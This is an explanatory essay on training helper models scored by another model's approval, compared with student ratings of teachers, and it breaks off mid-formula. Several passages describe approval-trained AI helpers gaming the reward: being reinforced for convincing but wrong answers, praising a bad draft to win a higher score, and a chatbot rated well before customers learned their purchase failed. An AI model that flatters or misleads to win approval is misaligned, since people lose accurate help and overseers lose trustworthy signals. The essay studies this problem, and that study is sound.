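# When a helper model is scored only by the approval of the model using it

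## The helper, the model that uses it and the score

A helper model is a language model that writes for another language model, called the user model. The helper supplies an answer, advice on what to do next, or an explanation of what went wrong. The user model reads that text and continues with its own task. A company that rents a powerful model usually cannot retrain it, but can train a small helper model to write notes for it. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) describes doing this with no access to the larger model beyond sending it prompts and reading its replies.

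The helper needs a score to learn from, and for many tasks there is no answer key. The cheapest score is then the opinion of the user model, or of another model standing in for it. This opinion is the approval score, and it may be a rating on a scale or a simple accept or reject. It is attractive for much the same reasons as ratings from human users, which developers can use instead of paid annotators' verdicts. According to the post *Targeted manipulation and deception emerge when optimizing*, user feedback costs nothing to collect, and there is potentially far more of it than annotator feedback.

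The method works as long as better help earns more approval. Universities have argued for decades over whether that holds when students rate their teachers, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers tested a similar assumption on language models.

### One round of training

Suppose the task is a question whose answer depends on facts from several documents. The helper receives the question, and in some designs the user model's work so far, and writes its help. The user model receives that help as extra text in its prompt and continues. The help then receives a score, and a training algorithm changes the helper's parameters to make text like the high-scoring help more likely before the next task. The user model is normally frozen, meaning its parameters do not change.

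Designs differ in what the advisor sees and whether it must give advice. One version in *How to Train Your Advisor* gives the advisor the user model's first attempt before the advisor writes anything. In *AdviSD* (2026), the advisor produces either advice or a fixed "no advice" signal before each of the user model's responses. After that signal, the user model responds as if it had no advisor.

The usual name for the adjusting step is reinforcement learning from a reward, the reward being whatever score the output received. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as shifting parameters to "make good tokens more likely", a token being a word or a piece of one. A common recipe, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), needs no absolute standard of quality. The helper writes several outputs for the same task, and the algorithm compares them with one another:

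advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If four outputs score 9, 7, 7 and 5, the mean is 7 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The algorithm makes every token of the top output more likely and every token of the bottom one less likely. The calculation doesn't take accuracy into account, so if all four outputs contain the same error, the one the rater scored highest still becomes more likely.

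Preference training does not require a numerical score from the rater, who instead picks the better of two outputs. The algorithm then makes the chosen text more likely relative to the rejected one. In older pipelines, developers first trained a reward model, a separate network that learned from such choices to score any text, and then ran reinforcement learning against it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), as Lambert recounts, pursues the same objective more simply by training on the pairs directly. Accept-or-reject verdicts can also supply the pairs. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trains a model to prefer the answers that a judge accepted over those it rejected.

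The rater can be a person, but in the experiments relevant here it is usually a judge, a language model with written instructions for scoring. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had their judges give each output an integer from 0 to 9. Integers are coarse, so they set the reward to the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge assigned to each. If a judge puts half its probability on 6 and half on 7, the reward is 6.5. They also tried judges that compare outputs two at a time, which takes much more computing because a group of eight outputs needs only eight single scores but contains 28 possible pairs.

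Training recipes commonly cap how far a single update can move the model, and some add a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out by default because it brought no improvement.

Many judges are reference-free. They receive the question and the proposed answer, with no correct answer to compare it to.

### Approved, correct, useful

Help can win approval, be correct, or improve the user model's answers. These are separate facts, and each needs its own measurement. In an invented example, a jacket costs 80 euros after a 20 per cent discount, and the user model has to work out the original price. The right answer is 100 euros. Without help, the user model finds it in 4 attempts out of 10 and otherwise tends to add 20 per cent to 80.

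| Helper's output | Judge's verdict | Correct? | User model right, with this help |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the 20 per cent back on: 80 + 16 = 96 euros." | Accept | No | 1 in 10 |
| "A discount lowers a price, so the jacket used to cost more than 80 euros." | Accept | Yes | 4 in 10 |
| "The 20 per cent is a share of the old price, and 80 is what remains of it." | Reject: no figure given | Yes | 9 in 10 |

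Training on these verdicts would reinforce the wrong sum and the empty truism alike. It would suppress the hint, the only output that helped.

Correctness takes an anchor, meaning a check that does not depend on anyone's approval, such as an answer key or a program's unit tests. With an anchor in hand one can also grade the judge. Take 100 answers, 40 of them correct. The judge accepts 36 of the correct answers and 30 of the 60 wrong ones, so its true-positive rate is 90 per cent and its false-positive rate 50 per cent. It has accepted 66 answers when only 40 deserved it. The difference of 26 points is the judge–truth gap, which Zhou breaks down as

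gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × share of correct answers rejected

or here 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.26. Someone with only the approval figures sees 66 per cent and cannot tell how much of it to believe. To find out, Zhou keeps a hidden anchor: an answer key that the judge never receives and that never serves as a reward. Training therefore puts no pressure on it, and a rise in acceptance with no matching rise in correct answers has to come from the judge's errors.

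Usefulness takes a comparison between the user model with help and the same model without it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SHERPA*, train a tutor for a small frozen "student" model and write the reward as a difference:

reward = chance that the student is right after tutoring − chance that it is right without tutoring

Testing the student repeatedly gives an estimate of both chances. Because the student is frozen, the second term is constant for each problem, so subtracting it does not change which tutoring the training favours, but it does change how to interpret the result. A success rate of 60 per cent with tutoring is an improvement if the student managed 30 per cent alone, but a decline if it managed 80.

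Help can do damage even when it comes from a capable model. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) gave Kimi K3, a large model from Moonshot AI, a critic that was another instance of Kimi K3 with instructions to advise. Kimi K3's success rate on MuSiQue, a test whose questions require chaining facts from several passages, fell from 38.56 to 30.19 per cent. The same untrained critic raised the success rate of a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, from 21.56 to 29.13 per cent. The usefulness of help therefore depends on both the helper and the model using it, and nobody can judge it from the help alone.

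The distinction also matters when choosing which version of a helper to keep. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026), a small advisor learns to reproduce advice from a teacher model. The developers run the user model with advice from each saved version of the advisor and keep the version that brings the largest improvement on held-out tasks, rather than the one that agrees most with the teacher.

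A reward based only on improvement gives zero to a model that was right before it read a peer's answer and stays right. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) points out this drawback and instead averages the improvement with the final score. Going from wrong to right then earns 1, staying right earns 0.5, staying wrong earns 0, and going from right to wrong earns −0.5.

### Who gives the score

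In the simplest design, which Liu and colleagues use, a judge only scores the output. The judge has no task of its own that depends on the output, so mistakes in the output have no consequences for the judge.

A user model that acts on the help before rating it can judge it better, at least if the rating comes late enough to reflect the result. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a shop in which a chatbot knows the features of three products and the customer does not. The customer, also a language model, asks questions, decides whether to buy and rates the service, either immediately or after learning whether the purchase met its requirement. Timing also mattered when human participants took the customer's place. They rated a chatbot trained on immediate ratings 3.74 out of 5 at the end of the conversation, but 2.65 once they knew what they had bought.

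A model can also judge itself. In Zhou's main experiment, one model writes answers, accepts or rejects them, and then trains on its own verdicts. This removes the need for a second model, but the same misconceptions are likely to affect both the answers and the verdicts. There is some evidence that scores from other models are more accurate. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) had twelve models score one another and themselves. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods, peer scores followed measured accuracy more closely than self-scores did.

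Some helpers assess their user's work as well as adding to it. The critic of Polezhaev and colleagues reads everything the user model has done so far, analyses it and recommends next steps. They reward it by the final outcome of the task. If the reward were the user model's approval instead, the critic would be assessing the same model that scores it, and might get a higher score for praising a bad draft than for pointing out its faults.

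Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed helpers for evaluators in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), calling the method recursive reward modelling. It was meant for work that a person cannot easily evaluate, such as a whole novel written by a machine. Simpler agents would summarise the plot, check the grammar and track the characters, and the person would use their help to grade the novel. These agents would themselves learn from the person's feedback on their help, so they resemble the approval-trained helper. The proposal left open whether a small helper's mistakes would fade out or lead to larger mistakes in the agent trained with its help.

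### The comparison with teaching

Student evaluations, the ratings that students give their teachers at the end of a course, began as feedback and became a reward. Stroebe (2020), in *Student Evaluations of Teaching Encourages Poor Teaching and Contributes to Grade Inflation*, traces them to two psychologists in the 1920s who intended the results only for the teacher. By 2010, 94 per cent of colleges in one survey collected them, and deans usually treated them as their main evidence on classroom teaching when they assessed staff, so a teacher's career depended partly on students' ratings.

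The two arrangements are fairly similar in structure. The teacher corresponds to the helper, the student to the user model, and what the student learns to the user model's unaided accuracy, meaning its success once the helper has stopped helping. A frozen model keeps only the text in its prompt, so Xu and colleagues leave the tutoring transcript there when they test their student. Their student is therefore "unaided" only in the sense that someone taking an open-notes exam is. They also block any tutoring message that gives away the final answer, because a student that copies the answer has learned nothing.

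Grades correspond to any assessment of the user model's work in the helper's output, so this part of the comparison applies only to helpers that assess. Stroebe describes teachers and students as being in an "implicit negotiation", in which teachers can offer good grades and easy courses and students can offer good ratings. Neither side has to intend a bargain. In one of his illustrations, a teacher with poor ratings asks a few students what to change, cuts the reading, shows some films, and ends up with a lighter course. Training a helper is more like this unplanned drift than a deliberate deal, because the algorithm has no intentions and moves the helper towards whatever raised the score.

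The comparison with students is imperfect because students choose their courses and share opinions of their instructors, whereas a user model in training is assigned its helper by the developers and receives no information from earlier users. Students choose partly by grades. In a study that Stroebe cites, when one instructor's course averaged A− and another's averaged B, the odds were two to one that a student would pick the first. After Cornell University began publishing median grades, the share of students enrolled in courses with a median of A rose by 42 per cent, while the share of such courses rose by only 16 per cent. Students also share their opinions widely, and one analysis of the website RateMyProfessors covered nearly 7.9 million ratings of some 190,000 professors. The closest a user model comes to choosing is in the tests by Polezhaev and colleagues, where it decides when to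 consult the critic, up to three times per task.

The number of ratings differs even more. In a French data set that Stroebe describes, 379 instructors received about 23,000 ratings, or about 60 each. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps with a batch of 1,024, and their judge graded every output, so a single run could involve more than 1.2 million gradings. A trick that works once on a frozen judge will also keep working, whereas a teacher faces new students every year, some of whom have been warned by earlier students.

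Usefulness is far easier to measure with models than with students. A developer can run the same frozen user model twice from the same starting point, once with the help and once without. A student can't both take a course and not take it, so education researchers compare parallel sections of one course whose students take a common exam, ideally with students assigned to sections at random.

Few model experiments reproduce the whole arrangement. Zhou and Liu and colleagues study approval, but their judges never use the answers they score. In the advisor experiments, a model does use the advice, but the helper is rewarded for outcomes instead of approval. Liang and colleagues come closest to combining use and approval, with simulated customers who act on advice and then rate it. Findings about judges therefore apply most safely to a user model that rates help as soon as it receives it, before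 the help has had any results.

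## Whether students' ratings track what they learn

Students usually rate a course in its last few weeks, before the final exam. They have had months of teaching but little chance to find out how well it worked, so their rating is partly a forecast. The same is largely true of a user model that scores its helper before the task is over. Researchers have published thousands of studies on whether student evaluations measure good teaching, but far fewer compare the ratings with a separate measure of learning, such as a common exam.

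### Many teachers, one exam

Researchers test whether ratings track learning by comparing parallel sections of one large course, which have different teachers but the same outline and final exam. Comparing a physicist's ratings with a historian's would reveal little, because their exams differ as well as their teaching. The researchers calculate the correlation between the sections' average ratings and their average exam scores. A correlation of 1 means that ratings and scores rise together in a straight line, 0 means no linear relation, and a negative correlation means that higher-rated sections tended to do worse on the exam.

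Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) point out in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* that universities can rarely assign students at random in such multisection studies. Strong students may then gather in one section, score well because of their prior ability, and rate the teacher highly because the course is going well for them. Careful studies allow for this by predicting each student's exam score from earlier grades or an ability test, then comparing sections only by how far their scores were above or below the predictions.

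For statistical purposes, the sample size is the number of sections. A course with 300 students in ten sections yields 300 questionnaires but only ten pairs of averages.

In 1981 Cohen published the first meta-analysis of such studies, statistically pooling results for 68 courses from 41 publications. The average correlation with exam results was .43 for ratings of the instructor and .47 for ratings of the course. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so instructor ratings accounted for about 18 per cent of the differences in exam results between sections. Cohen concluded that students "do a pretty good job of distinguishing among teachers". Reviewers cited the result for decades, and handbooks for new lecturers presented it as settled.

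### Small studies and large correlations

Cohen gave every study the same weight, although some had only five sections and more than a third had ten or fewer. Small studies become misleading when journals prefer statistically significant results. To be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, a correlation has to reach about .88 with five sections, .63 with ten and .36 with thirty. The small studies that are published will therefore tend to be those that happened to find a very high correlation.

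The individual results fit that explanation. Bendig published two studies of introductory psychology in 1953, each with five sections, and found correlations of .89 and −.80. The largest study that Uttl and colleagues include covered 190 sections of microeconomics and found a correlation of .04.

Uttl and colleagues took the number of sections in each study from the original publications and recalculated the averages. They also searched for every multisection study published up to January 2016 and found 97. To correct for the excess of small studies with high correlations, they fitted a curve of correlation against study size and used it to estimate the correlation expected in an extremely large study. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

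| Studies pooled | Average before correction | After correction for small studies |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen (1981), instructor ratings | .43 | .27 (.10 to .42) |
| Clayson (2009) | .33 | .06 (−.06 to .17) |
| Uttl and colleagues, all 97 studies | .23 | .12 (.03 to .21) |
| The 34 of those 97 that allow for students' prior ability | .16 | −.06 (−.17 to .07) |

Cohen's own studies still show a link after the correction, but it accounts for about 7 per cent of the differences between sections instead of 18. The link disappears in the bottom row, which adjusts for students' ability. That row matters most because, without the adjustment, a correlation may reflect which students were in each section.

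Clayson had already concluded in 2009 that ratings and learning were unrelated. He found an average correlation of .33, but it fell to .13 when he gave larger studies more weight, and he could not distinguish .13 from zero. However, he had mistakenly entered Cohen's entire meta-analysis as a single study with 35 sections. Uttl and colleagues removed it and got an even lower weighted average.

Ratings of particular qualities tracked learning no better than overall ratings did. In 1989 Feldman examined 31 aspects of teaching and found the strongest correlation, .57, for preparation and organisation, but it fell to .05 after correction.

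Researchers' conflicts of interest may also have inflated the correlations. *Conflict of interest explains the size of student evaluation of teaching* (2019) examines whether any authors of the same 97 studies had a stake in student ratings. Fifteen studies had an author who worked for or owned an organisation selling rating forms, and their average correlation was .58. The other 82 averaged .18. The 43 studies with no known conflict of any kind averaged .06. Older studies also reported higher correlations, with those published before 1981 averaging .31 and later ones .06.

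These comparisons can't show that the conflicts caused the high figures. The studies with commercial ties were also old and small, with 13 sections or fewer in 12 of the 15. The group without conflicts contains two extreme negative results, −.94 from eight sections and −.75 from twelve, which pull its average down. Still, commercial interest, small samples and selective publication would all push the early figures in the same direction, and the large recent studies by economists do not reproduce them.

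### Results after the course has ended

A final exam measures what students can do the week they take it. Teachers can raise exam scores by drilling likely questions, so high scores don't necessarily mean that students can still use the material a year later. To study whether learning lasts, researchers can estimate each teacher's value-added both for the course itself and for the courses that build on it. Value-added is the teacher's effect on students' results after adjusting for differences among the students.

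*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used data from the US Air Force Academy, where conditions for testing whether ratings track learning were unusually good. The registrar assigned students to sections at random, and students had to take the later mathematics and engineering courses even if they had done badly in introductory calculus. Every calculus section had the same syllabus and exam. Each professor graded one question for every student in the course, so a lenient professor could not raise the scores of a single section. The full data set covers 10,534 students and 421 teachers.

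Carrell and West measured how much calculus professors raised students' scores (their value-added), both in calculus and in later courses. On each measure, a professor one standard deviation above average raised scores by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation. But professors who ranked high on one measure tended to rank low on the other, with a correlation of −.68 between the two rankings. The ranking by student ratings correlated at .36 with value-added in calculus and at −.31 with value-added in later courses. The professor who ranked last for value-added in later courses ranked sixth in student ratings.

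On one of the six questions that Carrell and West report, students rated how much they had learned in the course. Students whose professors scored high on this question did better in calculus but worse in later courses, as with the other five questions.

The evidence for a negative relation is weaker than the rankings suggest. In the statistical model, the relation between the two kinds of value-added is estimated too imprecisely to distinguish from zero, and for three of the six rating questions the negative link with later results is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Carrell and West admit that they can only speculate about the cause. Inexperienced professors, whose students did better in calculus and worse afterwards, may have taught more closely to the exam, which all professors saw in advance. Alternatively, students who did badly in calculus may have worked harder later to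 catch up, which would make their calculus professor look better than deserved.

Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Milan. They followed about 1,200 students who entered in 1998. The university had randomly assigned these students to a class for each compulsory course. The researchers measured a class's effectiveness by its students' grades in other compulsory courses taken in the same term or later, adjusting for class size, classmates and lecture times. Classes that were one standard deviation more effective were rated about half a standard deviation lower on overall teaching quality, enough to move a teacher from the middle of the ratings to the 31st percentile. When the researchers measured effectiveness by grades in the course itself, classes that were one standard deviation more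 effective were rated 0.24 standard deviations higher.

Braga and colleagues tested whether past grades explained the pattern by repeating their estimates while controlling for each student's earlier results. If students worked harder after a bad teacher and a poor grade, controlling for those results should have changed which teachers looked effective. The new estimates closely matched the old ones, so extra effort after a bad course is a less likely explanation at Bocconi, although this does not settle what happened at the Air Force Academy.

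Another natural experiment comes from a university where first-year students enrol in bundles of three sections and so cannot pick individual instructors. Boring, Ottoboni and Stark treat this as equivalent to random assignment, and their paper's title states their conclusion: *Student Evaluations of Teaching (Mostly) Do Not Measure Teaching Effectiveness*.

Random assignment is rare, which had confined such research to a few institutions. *Instructor Value-Added in Post-Secondary Education* (Warnick, Light and Yim, 2025) offers a method that needs only transcripts. Two students in the same organic chemistry course may choose different instructors because one is heading for medical school and the other for a career in chemistry. Their earlier courses are a clue to those plans, so the method uses a clustering algorithm to group students who have taken similar courses before. It then compares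 students from the same group who took the same course with different instructors.

They checked the method at Purdue University, where an algorithm had assigned students to sections at random among those with the same stated preferences. The new method's rankings of instructors correlated at .83 with rankings based on random assignment. They also used value-added measured before random assignment began to predict students' grades afterwards. A predicted gain of one point would ideally correspond to a real gain of one point. The real gain was 0.72 points with the new method and 0.33 with the usual one, which controls only for earlier grades and entrance scores. The new method is therefore much better than the usual one, though not as good as random assignment.

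For Texas Tech, Warnick and colleagues also collected student evaluations from 2006 to 2023, covering about 3,200 instructors. Instructors rated one standard deviation higher for teaching had 0.10 standard deviations higher value-added to next-semester grades. For overall ratings of the instructor, the figure was 0.08. The links between ratings and value-added to students' earnings six years after entering college were all within 0.02 of zero, and none was statistically significant. Ratings were more closely related to how generously an instructor graded than to value-added on either outcome.

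| Study | How students came to have their teachers | Ratings and results in the same course | Ratings and later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrell and West, Air Force Academy | Random assignment | Positive: correlation of .36 between rankings | Negative: −.31 between rankings |
| Braga and colleagues, Bocconi | Random assignment | Positive: 0.24 standard deviations | Negative: about 0.5 standard deviations |
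| Warnick and colleagues, Texas Tech | Own choice, with statistical matching | Not compared | Slightly positive for grades (0.08 to 0.10), about zero for earnings |

The Texas result contradicts the negative link found at the Air Force Academy and Bocconi, and this may be partly because the outcomes were measured differently. Students at those two schools went on to fixed sequences of courses with common exams. Students in Texas chose their next courses, so their next-semester grades depend partly on that choice. As Warnick and colleagues acknowledge, an instructor can affect later grades by influencing which courses students take as well as by teaching them more. But the Texas data cover many subjects, while the Air Force Academy ratings cover only calculus. The studies leave the direction of the link between ratings and later results uncertain, but none of them finds a strong positive link.

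### Why learners misjudge their learning

The best-known demonstration that style can win approval is *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973). Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly coached an actor to talk about game theory in medical education with warmth and jokes, but also with invented words, contradictions and almost no content. They introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an expert on the mathematics of human behaviour. Three audiences with 55 members in all, including psychiatrists, psychologists and educators, saw him live or on film, and most of their answers to a questionnaire were favourable.

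The experiment did not test learning or compare the lecture with a sound one, so it showed only that an audience can like an empty lecture. Later researchers filmed lectures that varied the amount of content and the liveliness of delivery separately, then tested viewers and asked for their ratings. Abrami, Leventhal and Perry pooled these experiments in *Educational Seduction* (1982). Lively delivery had a substantial effect on ratings and a small one on test results, while the reverse was true of content.

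Delivery can also change how much people expect to remember. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2013), Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues showed people one of two videos of the same short scientific explanation. The speaker either stood upright and spoke fluently while looking at the camera, or hunched over her notes and read haltingly. Viewers of the fluent version expected to remember more, but both groups remembered about the same amount when tested. The viewers of the fluent version had apparently mistaken ease of listening for a sign of learning.

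Students who judge their learning by how easy a class feels may underestimate how much they learn from classes that take effort. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* by randomly assigning Harvard physics students to either a lecture by an experienced, highly rated instructor or an active class, in which students work on problems themselves instead of mainly listening. Both groups received the same content and handouts, and the instructor did not try to persuade anyone that one method was better. Students in the active classes learned more but felt that they had learned less.

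The survey answers were close to those that universities collect. According to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, the lecture students agreed more strongly that they had learned a great deal and that the instructor was effective, and were more inclined to want all their physics courses taught that way. Deslauriers and McCarty repeated the experiment the following semester and got the same outcome. The experiment used random assignment and a proper test, and it shows that students' answers about how much they have learned can rank two kinds of teaching in the wrong order. It compares two methods over short periods, so it does not establish that the best-rated lecturer in a department teaches the least. In *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, Deslauriers and McCarty advise teachers to tell students that cognitive struggle is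 a sign of deep learning.

How well students know the subject also matters. Uttl and colleagues point to experiments by Kruger and Dunning, published in 1999, in which Cornell students estimated their own skill in logic and grammar. The most competent tended to underestimate their rank, while the least competent believed their work deserved a B or better when it had earned a D or an F. Students who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one have little basis for judging whether the teacher helped them learn.

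Students may also judge their learning correctly and still give a low rating, because they are reporting how satisfied they are. Braga and colleagues build a small model on this assumption. In it, teachers differ in how much of their time goes into real teaching, which pays off only if students work, and how much into drilling for the exam, which gives everyone the same grade without effort:

grade = μ × h(effort) + (1 − μ) × drilled grade

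satisfaction = grade − effort² ÷ (2 × ability)

μ is the share of real teaching, and h describes how effort turns into grades. Each student chooses the level of effort that satisfies them most, then rates the teacher according to that satisfaction.

Suppose one unit of effort produces one grade point under real teaching, and drilling gives everyone 8 points out of 20. A student with ability 12 does best under real teaching by putting in 12 units of effort. The grade rises to 12, but the effort subtracts 6 from the student's satisfaction, leaving it at 6, compared with 8 under the teacher who drills. This student learns more from real teaching but rates it lower. A student with ability 18 earns 18 points and loses 9 to effort, which leaves satisfaction at 9, so this student prefers real teaching.

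The model predicts that ratings should be less misleading in classes with many able students, and the Bocconi data fit this prediction. In the quarter of classes with the most students who had high entry-test scores, the negative link between ratings and later results was about a quarter as strong as in the whole sample. Ratings also fell on cold and rainy days. Students filled in the forms before that day's lecture and were rating the whole course, so the weather could hardly have changed the teaching they were assessing and probably affected their mood instead.

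Misjudgement and dissatisfaction need different remedies. A student who mistakes fluency for learning might rate more accurately after seeing test results. A student who knows the hard course taught more but still resents it would need to be asked a different question or given a reason to care about later results. With a helper model, misjudgement is probably the more likely problem, because a user model does not tire of working through a hint. But a user model trained on human preferences could still have learned to favour answers that spare the reader effort.

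### The defence of ratings

Many specialists still defend student evaluations. Marsh wrote in 2007 that multisection studies support the evaluations' validity "perhaps more than any other area" of research on them. Benton and Cashin reached a similar conclusion in 2012. The paper on conflicts of interest notes that Marsh had founded a company around a rating questionnaire and that Benton worked for a non-profit that sells one. Neither fact refutes their arguments, some of which are good.

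One of the better arguments concerns noise. A section's exam average depends on many things besides the teacher, so even a perfect rating would correlate with it only modestly. Carrell and West provide the figures for a rough calculation. In their calculus course, lasting differences between professors contribute a variance of 0.0028 to students' standardised scores. Whatever else a section has in common in a given term contributes 0.0255. Differences between individual students contribute 0.7012, or 0.0351 once they are averaged over a section of 20. The highest correlation that a perfect rating of the professor could reach with the average of one section is then

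√(0.0028 ÷ (0.0028 + 0.0255 + 0.0351)) = .21

If the rating also captured everything particular to that section in that term, the ceiling would be .67. The corrected average of .12 from the 97 studies looks respectable against a ceiling of .21. Correlations of .8 or .9 can't be taken at face value, because they exceed even the higher ceiling. The calculation does little to explain the results from Bocconi and the Air Force Academy, because noise weakens a correlation but does not systematically turn a positive one negative.

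Defenders can also question the correction for small studies, which assumes that large and small studies would otherwise agree. Among studies that allow for ability, Uttl and colleagues find an average correlation of .20 (interval .06 to .34) when they leave out two extreme results and make no correction. With the correction, it is −.05. Which figure is more accurate depends largely on whether small studies report higher correlations because of selective publication or for another reason, such as small courses making it easier for students to judge their teachers. The near-zero results of the largest studies support selective publication, but the correction method alone cannot prove it.

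Better evidence for ratings comes from schools. The Measures of Effective Teaching project, funded by the Gates Foundation, studied about 3,000 American teachers from 2009. Pupils filled in a questionnaire about what happened in class, such as whether the class stayed busy or wasted time. *Learning about Teaching* (2010), which reported the project's first findings, compared pupils' answers in one class with test gains in another class taught by the same teacher. Teachers whose pupils answered favourably tended to produce larger gains. Using separate classes matters because a group of pupils having a good year could otherwise have raised both the ratings and the gains.

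In the project's second year, schools assigned classes to participating teachers at random. *Have We Identified Effective Teachers?* (Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2013) reports that a combined score from the year before, made up of test gains, classroom observations and pupil surveys, predicted which teachers' new classes would gain more. This is a strong test of the combined score but a weaker one of the surveys, since past test gains alone would have predicted a good deal. The study measured the new classes' gains with tests at the end of the same school year, the kind of near-term result that ratings also tracked at Bocconi and the Air Force Academy. The researchers collected the surveys for a study, so teachers had little to gain by courting favourable answers.

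### When ratings carry information

Ratings have best predicted short-term results. In both random-assignment studies with a common exam, students gave higher ratings to teachers who raised scores in the current course, even though they gave those ratings before the exam. A user model that needs help with one answer, and will never face a related problem, resembles a student who only has to pass this exam, so the positive correlations are the relevant ones for its helper. If the user model has to use the help throughout a long task, or work without it later, the follow-on courses are the better comparison. For those courses, ratings either predicted little or were higher for teachers whose students later did worse.

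The rater also needs some competence in the subject. The Bocconi results suggest that more able students give less misleading ratings, but even in the most able classes, higher ratings did not go with better later results. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, customers rated the chatbot either at once or after learning what they had bought. The results suggest that seeing the outcome can partly make up for a lack of expertise.

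Averaging more ratings reduces only the errors that raters don't share. If each student's rating contains an independent error of one point, the average of 100 ratings has an error of about a tenth of a point. But rain can affect the whole class's ratings, and a fluent lecturer impresses most of the audience, so averaging doesn't remove those errors. Copies of one language model are likely to share even more of their errors than classmates do, so asking a model judge the same question 100 times can make its score more stable without making it more accurate.

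The wording of the questions probably matters less than one might hope. Pupils can report whether a class wasted time more reliably than how much they learned, which may be one reason ratings track learning better in schools. But at the Air Force Academy, the question about clear and well-organised instruction had the same negative link with later results as the question about learning.

The value of a weak correlation depends on how it is used. Suppose a developer has four versions of a helper and keeps the one with the highest approval score. The highest of four random draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. If approval and real usefulness are linearly related, the expected gain in usefulness is 1.03 times their correlation. With Cohen's .43 the gain is 0.44 standard deviations, and with a correlation of .10, like the one for next-semester grades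 at Texas Tech, it is 0.10. With the −.31 from the Air Force Academy, choosing the favourite lowers expected usefulness by 0.32 standard deviations, so the developer would do better to pick at random.

The calculation assumes that the correlation stays the same while people act on it. This assumption is reasonable for a single choice among four finished helpers. It is much less reasonable when teachers have learned what raises their ratings, or when a training algorithm has made thousands of updates to raise its score.

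## Lenient grading: how the person rated can raise the rating

Teachers who want better ratings can try to teach better, or they can give higher grades, which takes much less work. Courses with higher grades get higher ratings on average. *Why Good Teaching Evaluations May Reward Bad Teaching* (Stroebe, 2016) cites a review by Johnson that put the correlation between grades and ratings at about .31 between classes and .21 between students in the same class. Pooled estimates suggest grades account for about 10 per cent of the differences in ratings.

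Those figures alone do not show that lenient grading raises a teacher's ratings. A class may have high grades because the teacher was generous or because the students learned a lot.

### Why high grades and high ratings go together

Defenders of student evaluations argue that high grades and high ratings go together because students who are taught well learn more, so they do better in the exam and think well of the teacher. If so, these students should also do better in later courses.

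Students may instead be rewarding teachers for generous grades or punishing them for harsh ones. Stroebe doubts that they reward generosity, because students see a grade as a verdict on their work rather than a gift. Ratings are also anonymous, so the teacher would never know who had returned the favour. He finds it more plausible that some angry students take revenge for a poor grade.

Students who can't tell how much they have learned may also take an A as evidence that the teaching worked. Students who get a D may blame the teacher because that is more comfortable than doubting their own ability. Students tend to credit themselves for good grades, so if this explanation is right, low grades should lower ratings more than high grades raise them.

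Finally, the link may come from who takes the course. Able and interested students may choose certain courses, earn high grades there and enjoy themselves, whatever the teacher does.

| Explanation | Students in the same class | Results in later courses | If a rule lowers grades but leaves teaching alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students learned more | No link, because all had the same teacher | Better after highly rated teachers | Ratings stay the same |
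| Students repay generosity or punish strictness | Higher grade, higher rating | No better, perhaps worse | Ratings fall |
| Students infer quality from their grade | Higher grade, higher rating, mainly because of low grades | No better, perhaps worse | Ratings fall |
| Better students choose certain courses | Higher grade, higher rating, if keen students both earn and enjoy more | Better, until researchers allow for ability | Ratings stay the same unless different students enrol |

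The correlation within classes counts against the first explanation, though a keen student might learn more than a bored one from the same lectures and honestly rate them higher. Greenwald and Gillmore therefore asked students at the University of Washington to rate things that hardly depend on teaching, such as the legibility of the instructor's handwriting and the quality of the classroom. Within a class, students who expected higher grades rated even these more favourably. The expected grade seems to affect every rating on the form, although enthusiasm might also lead a student to rate the handwriting more generously.

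Greenwald and Gillmore found that students in high-grading courses worked less than others. Babcock found the same in nearly 8,000 classes at the University of California, San Diego, where a one-point rise in the expected grade went with about 0.94 fewer hours of study a week. If the high grades came from more learning, one would expect these students to work at least as hard as others. A very clear teacher could save students some time, but lenient grading explains the pattern more simply.

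In the 1970s, psychologists tested the effect of grades on ratings directly by changing the grades and keeping the teaching the same. Holmes gave students who had earned an A or a B either the grade they expected or the next one down. The students who got the lower grade rated the instructor significantly lower on 5 of 19 questions. Whether they had earned an A or a B made no difference to the ratings, so disappointment seems to have mattered more than the grade itself.

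Vasta and Sarmiento graded one section of a psychology course on a generous scale and another on a strict scale, although the two had similar test scores. The leniently graded section gave higher ratings on 16 of 18 questions about the course and 24 of 32 about the instructors. They calculated that chance would produce such a result less than one time in a hundred. But students tend to answer all the questions on such a form alike, so comparing two sections on 50 questions gives much weaker evidence than 50 separate findings would.

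Better evidence comes from Wellesley College, a women's college near Boston. In autumn 2004 it ruled that average grades in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students should not exceed 3.33 on a four-point scale, which is a B+. Most departments in the humanities and social sciences had been grading above that level and had to come down. The natural sciences, mathematics and economics already complied. Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014), in *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, compared the two groups:

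effect of the ceiling = (after − before, in departments that had to change) − (after − before, in the others)

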